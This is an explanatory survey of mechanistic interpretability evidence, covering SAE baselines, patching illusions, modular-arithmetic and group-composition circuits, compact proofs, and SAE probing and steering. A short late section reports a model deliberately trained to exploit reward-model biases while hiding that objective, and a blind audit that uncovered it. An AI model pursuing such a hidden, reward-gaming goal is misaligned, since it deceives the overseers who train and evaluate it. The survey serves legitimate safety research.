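In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines how active each dictionary item is, and its decoder holds the items' directions. The team trained one version with fixed random directions and another with a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

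These are the average results of three runs for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Concept detection measures the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most relevant dictionary item, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests, for example, whether changing dictionary items can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it names for Parisians.

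Across two models and several SAE designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

The editing scores also need their own baseline. Each score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on the model Llama-3-8B reconstructed none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The score of 0.55 for frozen directions is poor against that baseline. Fully trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B reached only about 0.53, so a near-tie on that model is very weak evidence.

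The soft-frozen SAE edits as well as the trained one, but its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but training could still move it much closer to one.

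The scores for labels and concept detection are the main problem. Soft-frozen SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for trained ones, and random directions scored 0.69 at detecting concepts, against 0.72 for learned ones. With 73,728 items in the dictionary, some will match a common concept by chance, so a detection score means little without a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

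### Patching through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead. Researchers who think that features are directions sometimes patch an activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on prompts A and B lie along it, the patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching along a direction can give a false positive. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second can change the model's answer, but it normally has no effect because it is 0 on both prompts. Replacing prompt B's component along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, with prompt A's moves the activation on prompt B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1,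 so the answer changes, as if the model normally used the diagonal.

The team reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. An automatic search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. The effect may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they don't reject the method.

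In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that later layers can't read, then check whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied this check to a toy network with three hidden units, the third of which carries the signal. Only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the check would have rejected the right answer. They also note that in the GPT-2 experiment, patching the MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. They would consider that a failure to find anything, since the figure in their own work is often around 85%.

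Both criticisms are fair and weaken the evidence that the problem is common in real models, but the example with two numbers doesn't depend on the disputed check. One could describe the same layer as holding two signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Wu and colleagues would call that a discovery about the network's hidden structure, while Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain such pairs. Researchers can also patch the whole layer, which in the example turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. If a direction seems crucial but patching the whole layer makes no difference, researchers should be suspicious.

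### Systems with a known answer

A null baseline catches false positives, but some methods give results only when a real mechanism is present and still describe it wrongly. The "Donkey Kong transistors" that Jonas and Kording found in a microprocessor are an example. A randomly wired chip couldn't run the game, so the method would find no such transistors in it and would pass the null baseline.

Researchers can catch such errors by building systems whose right answer they know in advance. For circuits, these include the compiled models and the network with a planted indirect-object circuit. For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active items.

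When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. One found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the features could be recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the features recovered were the most common ones.

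This is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. It is weaker evidence about SAEs on language models, whose features may not be independent or point in random directions. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real activations, where versions with frozen parts again came close to the fully trained version.

### Which methods have a sound baseline

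Circuit research has some of the best baselines, and good circuits clearly beat random ones in tests by Shi and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues. This supports the common defence that methods that intervene on a network pass tests that observational methods fail, but the advantage shrinks when researchers search for what to intervene on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which a sufficiently flexible search found high-scoring explanations that attributed to a network algorithms it did not implement, and even found explanations for random networks.

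Researchers can compare results from probes, saliency maps and SAEs with results from a randomised copy of the model, as long as they remember that the copy still carries structure from its input. Randomising one block of layers helps to show where a finding arises, and using a partly trained copy helps to show when. Researchers can also compare SAEs with the frozen versions. They can test labels based on top examples on new text and compare them with random directions. Directions found by search have no agreed baseline, as the dispute over dormant pathways shows.

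So the field's methods now have baselines, but it is much less clear how often researchers use them. Neuroscientists have counted how often brain-imaging studies correct for multiple tests. In five journals in 2008, 347 of 490 studies (71%) did so, according to figures in the salmon article. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41% reported no formal correction. A comparable count for interpretability is hard to find.

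## Does a network have one correct explanation?

Even when a method finds real structure in a network, more than one explanation of that structure may pass researchers' tests. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence rules out every rival. Small networks trained on a single mathematical task are the best place to look for rivals, because researchers can run them on every possible input. The field's best-verified explanations also come from these networks.

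### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The correct answer is the sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

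According to the team, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. It turns each input a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the frequency of the wave.
2. It combines the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
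3. For each possible answer c, it uses a third identity:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
   The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
4. It does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to get a score for each c.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At k = 14, a number's place on the circle is 14 times the number, in 113ths of a turn, ignoring complete turns. That puts 100 at 44 and 50 at 22, which add up to 66, where 37 lies. But 45 lies right beside it at 65, so at this frequency the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The other frequencies separate them. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

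Nanda and colleagues had four lines of evidence. Values throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. The network's representation of the numbers uses only six of 56 possible frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. The weights that connect the neurons to the output contain a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies and almost nothing else. Finally, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons.

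The fourth line of evidence was ablation. If the account is right, the network should depend only on those ten sines and cosines. When the team removed the corresponding ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss (prediction error) rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell to half its original value. The account could easily have failed this test, for example if the network had also relied on a table of memorised answers.

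The team then used the explanation to study how the network had learned. The circular mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden jump in performance came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated measures of such hidden progress. However, researchers have to understand the finished network before they can define these measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come.

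### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm that Nanda's team had described, which Zhong's team calls the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that a network always gave both inputs the same weight, it learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds two angles, which requires multiplying values together, and attention makes this possible. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle in which the midpoint lies. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The scores for an answer c are

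Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

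The two formulas make different predictions, so Zhong and colleagues could test them. In the modified network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, which only the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept just one of the network's circles, accuracy fell to zero for inputs that differed by particular amounts. With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

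A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have been fairly satisfied with 75%. Much of the evidence from the network that adds modulo 113 would probably look the same in a Pizza network, since both algorithms use circles, waves and a few frequencies. Researchers could tell which measurements mattered only once they had a specific alternative to compare with the Clock.

This result refutes the idea that every network trained on a task will find the same algorithm. It does not refute the idea that each network has one correct explanation, because the two networks differ and experiments can tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues could influence which algorithm a network learned by strengthening attention, which favoured the Clock, or widening the layers, which favoured the Pizza. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged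 the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The team left the others largely unexplained.

Later papers have added more variants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to the network's random starting weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds networks whose input weights look more like square waves than smooth ones. It also builds idealised networks from the positions of these waves, and they reach 95.8% accuracy even when the trained networks they come from score 0.40%. The paper concludes that the right algorithm was already present and needed only sharpening. That may be so, but some of the accuracy may come from the idealisation, and an idealised network that succeeds where the trained network fails doesn't faithfully describe what the trained network does.

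### The group-composition dispute

In the next case, researchers disagreed about how to explain the same kind of network. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same result as a single rearrangement in the set, and researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to predict which one.

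Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, and the score is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

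Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two of the group's representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Networks with different starting weights learned different sets of representations. The researchers took these results as support for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

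Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Nearly every neuron sorted the rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all those that move object 1 to position 5".

One of their neurons checks whether two rearrangements together move object 1 to position 5. They do so if the first moves object 1 to some position and the second moves whatever is in that position to position 5. The neuron assigns each of the five possible positions a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) and reverses the signs for the second rearrangement. The two numbers add up to zero when the positions match. Otherwise the total is positive or negative. The neuron rules out this outcome when the total is positive,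 and a partner neuron with opposite signs rules it out when the total is negative. There are 25 facts of this kind, and together they identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication account fitted a coset account equally well. They also tested predictions of the coset account. For example, if a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero, replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should lower the loss, because one neuron could then respond to both positive and negative totals. The loss did fall, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

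Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai's team and Stander's team had each noticed something true. With three objects, for example, the six possible rearrangements correspond to the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, each of which has a matrix and moves the triangle's corners onto one another. A neuron uses the entries of a matrix to calculate where it sends one particular corner, as Chughtai's team had seen. The result is the same for every rearrangement that sends the corner to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset, as Stander's team had seen. With five objects, the network can use five evenly spaced points in four dimensions instead of the corners of a triangle.

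Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLUs could multiply matrices, and many sets of weights would fit the coset description without solving the task. On the new account, there is a neuron for each pair of points b and b′, and the score of an answer z for inputs x and y is

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where a is a fixed vector. If z is correct, x⁻¹ z y⁻¹ is the operation that changes nothing, so each term compares b directly with b′. The comparison would lower the score most when b and b′ are the same point, but then the ReLU is zero and the term disappears. A wrong answer doesn't avoid the penalty in this way.

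The formula also explains a puzzling result in the first paper. Networks learn one representation far more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points, and so at least 100.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in the interventions that had made Stander and colleagues confident in the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction, which showed that a false account would also have passed these tests.

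Each team had correctly described individual neurons and mistaken that for an explanation of the whole network. Lan and colleagues open their call for auditing with this dispute and blame inconsistent methods for making the two accounts impossible to compare. But both studies used the same architecture and task, and the mistake about neurons was the more basic problem.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

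Wu and colleagues judged the three accounts with compact proofs, the method that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks attend about 3.4 times more to a number than to the one just below it, and then copy the number they attend to most.

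A proof of this kind starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose that on some input the idealised network scores the right answer 3 points above any other. If the unexplained parts of the real network can change that lead by at most 2 points, the real network must also be right. If they could change it by 4, the proof can't count that input as correct. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that the proof can count as correct. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but the guaranteed accuracy will then usually be low.

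This is harsher than ordinary ablation, because a proof must assume the unexplained parts take their worst possible values. The 151 networks in the study had an average accuracy of 99.92%, which Gross and colleagues established by running every input. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about four million times less computation and guaranteed 95.3%. Shorter proofs, which relied on more of the explanation, guaranteed about 70% or less, because the unexplained parts were individually small but could add up to a large error in the worst case.

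Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each. Using their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half the networks, the account gave no guarantee. Many of these networks departed from it, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, and the team could not get a useful one from the matrix account either.

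The successes are strong evidence for the new account. The failures are weaker evidence against the older ones, because Wu and colleagues had to turn their rivals' informal descriptions into proofs themselves and accept that they may have made some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. Their own account unifies the earlier ones for about half of the networks they trained. A compact proof also can't show that an explanation is the only one, since a different explanation might lead to an equally short proof.

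### Checking the steps together

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a more general test. They treat both the network and its explanation as a sequence of steps, and require the researcher to specify how to translate the network's activations into the explanation's symbols and back again. An explanation must then satisfy four conditions (axioms) on nearly all inputs:

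- After any number of steps, the explanation's symbols match the translated activations.
- Each single step gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own activations.
- Replacing the network's first steps, however many, with the explanation's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

Checking steps one at a time is not enough, because errors can build up. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, an explanation with ten steps could be wrong on as many as 10%, and one with 100 steps could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence for the modular addition network covered individual steps but not the steps in combination. They re-examined that network and report that the explanation satisfies all four conditions. They also explained a new network that decides whether a logical formula with up to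 five variables can be true. It appears to work by trying possible combinations of true and false for the variables.

Palumbo and colleagues regard the four conditions as necessary but perhaps not always sufficient, and more than one explanation could satisfy them.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively, beginning with one that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

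The team tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then work out what its parts do. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits were perfectly accurate, and together they had 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 each. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where its steps might happen. The team tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

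The median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one.

These totals exaggerate the problem because a circuit needs to give the right output for only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, and adding a useless neuron to a perfect circuit creates another that counts as perfect. Méloux and colleagues reply that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest, and that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. But they did not require circuits to pass a completeness test, which would probably eliminate many of the 85.

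Some of the variety also comes from describing neurons as logic gates. A neuron that adds the two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts anything above 0 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if only 2 counts, it computes AND. "Adds the inputs" is a better description than either label, but the study allowed only two values.

The evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that the numbers from tiny networks don't apply directly to larger models, although the search covered only the chosen groups.

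A network can also use several circuits to produce the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study that found such parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B. A complete account has to include all of them rather than treat them as competing explanations. The 2026 paper also explains that if either of two such pathways is enough to produce the answer, restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run will reveal both, but disabling them one at a time in a normal run will reveal neither.

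### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. A researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network by mapping each of its variables to some part of the network's activations. Changing a variable should then have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such changes for which the two outputs agree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls causal abstraction a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and cites the work by Méloux and colleagues on its limits. It also notes that the formal definition is all-or-nothing, so it is awkward to apply to explanations that are partly right.

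Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that almost any network matches almost any algorithm if nothing limits the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The mapping can then act as a lookup table. If a layer's activations are slightly different for every input, someone who knows the activations can work out the input and, from it, any variable in any algorithm for the task. To imitate a change to that variable, the table only has to supply activations that make the later layers give the required output.

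This argument assumes that no two inputs produce identical activations at the layer in question, and that the later layers can produce every possible answer from some activations. Both assumptions are easy to meet, since activations are long lists of precise numbers that will rarely coincide. The argument depends mostly on a third assumption, that the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes. A perfect score then shows only that the information is present, which is all that a successful probe shows.

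Researchers can respond by limiting the mapping, for example by requiring each variable to correspond to a direction in the activations. This rules out lookup tables, so it is again possible for an algorithm to fail the test, as the "carry the one" account of addition did when Mueller and colleagues tested it. But the limit assumes something about how networks store information. The search will miss any variable that a network doesn't store as a direction, and Hewitt's counterexamples suggest that such variables are possible. Allowing slightly more complicated mappings would help, but researchers haven't agreed how complicated a mapping can be before success is no longer evidence for the algorithm. Lan and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing such a result has to examine these assumptions as well as the score.

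Limiting the mapping also doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues allowed each logic gate to correspond to only one neuron when they interpreted circuits, but they still found thousands of interpretations.

### Several true descriptions

Another reply is that a network can have several correct explanations without contradiction. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. In modular addition, the trigonometric identities and the multiplication of rotation matrices are the same calculation in different notation. Even the Clock and the Pizza may have something in common at a more abstract level, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single algorithm behind the different accounts.

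This reply works for the group-composition dispute, where representations and cosets were both in the weights. It works less well for the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. If one explanation places a step in one neuron and another places it in a different neuron, they imply different results when someone disables the first neuron. An experiment can settle that factual dispute.

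Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, choosing between them has no practical consequences. But researchers can check every input only in toy networks. In a language model, two explanations may make the same predictions for everything anyone has tried but different predictions for an unfamiliar prompt. A researcher who has a rival explanation can search for cases where the predictions differ, as Zhong and colleagues did with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

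## Do the explanations predict or achieve anything that simpler methods do not?

Predicting a result tests an explanation more strictly than fitting a plausible story to it afterwards, because nobody can adjust the prediction once the result is known. Comparing a method with a simpler one tests whether the method's success is evidence for the explanation behind it. Suppose a classifier built on labelled features catches 90% of dangerous requests. If a program that counts suspicious words also catches 90%, the classifier's success gives little reason to believe the labels are correct.

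### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They chose this task partly because they expected SAEs to do well at it. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

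The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and alterations that were not in the training data.

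The team scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE item couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 items were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

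The prediction clearly failed, but it is less clear what can be concluded about features. The SAEs were discarding some relevant information, because a linear probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may also have failed because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or because the SAE represents accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won.

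The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. An item that responded to question marks was among the best at telling the two collections apart in an early version of the data, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues, which probably also helped the linear probe that the SAEs were competing against. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. Two people worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

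Smith and colleagues say their own result alone would not have changed their direction. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few clear successes involved narrow tasks. The team therefore set aside its fundamental research on SAEs, kept using them to explore data and puzzling behaviour, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

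### Steering a model towards a concept

One of those disappointments came from a Stanford group that includes Potts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, the group took 500 concepts from existing labels for SAE items. Each label might be wrong about when its item is active or about what happens when someone amplifies it.

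For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer graded 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
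|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE item with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than SAEs at both tasks. The second SAE method also had labelled examples and used them to find a better item, but it still steered worse than difference-in-means.

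Counting words worked almost as well as most of the methods that read activations, so a high detection score on these texts gives little information about a network's internals. The probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, which shows that a method can detect a concept well without controlling it well.

Losing to prompting counts against SAEs as a practical tool, but it is weak evidence about whether their features are real, because developers train models to follow prompts. The label results are more informative, since they show that a feature's published label was a poor guide both to when the feature was active and to what it did. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the automatic labelling system, which tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

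Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those labels using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where people tag questions by topic, such as "baseball". They looked for SAE items that were active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They dropped rare tags, as well as items that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also used sparser SAEs than AxBench had, but further tests suggested this made little difference.

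At several of the sites, the selected SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The paper's subtitle claims that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but they still did worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAEs on new ones. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on AxBench's, probably because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

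Jørgensen and Hansen write that they chose the steering strength separately for each item, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, state that they chose it separately for every concept, so the two studies may not differ here. Jørgensen and Hansen credit the improvement to their new labels and their way of selecting items. When they sampled 100 items at random and used the old labels, they got results close to AxBench's, which supports this explanation.

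Jørgensen and Hansen's best evidence for the labels is that the selected items introduced the intended topic nearly as reliably as prompting did. This remained largely true when they stopped filtering items by effect on the output. So labels based only on when an item was active predicted what it would do when amplified. This is a success for those labels, but it doesn't show that a typical item in the dictionary has an accurate label.

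### A model with a hidden objective

Auditing a model is closer to the use that safety researchers have in mind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe the audit that Amodei cited as a success for interpretability. They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

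Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability added. The training data included documents that described the biases, so a team might have found the biases by searching the text. No team had the data without the model's internals, and four teams are too few to control for differences in skill.

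### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic returned to the same model in 2026 with a new tool. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to say them. They asked how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

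J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They use "J-space" for the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

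The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that helps it predict the model's output. Both are useful baselines because they also produce a direction for every token.

The main experiment tests a prediction about an intermediate step that the model does not write out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. If the model uses that concept to look up the answer, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

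Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" by swapping the amounts of the two directions in the activation. If the directions are perpendicular, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and nothing else changes. The model then answered 6.

In 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using the other two lenses' directions worked less often in all three models. Swapping spider for ant took effect earlier than swapping 8 for 6, by about 17% of the model's depth. The team made this comparison to check whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", in which case both swaps should work at the same layers.

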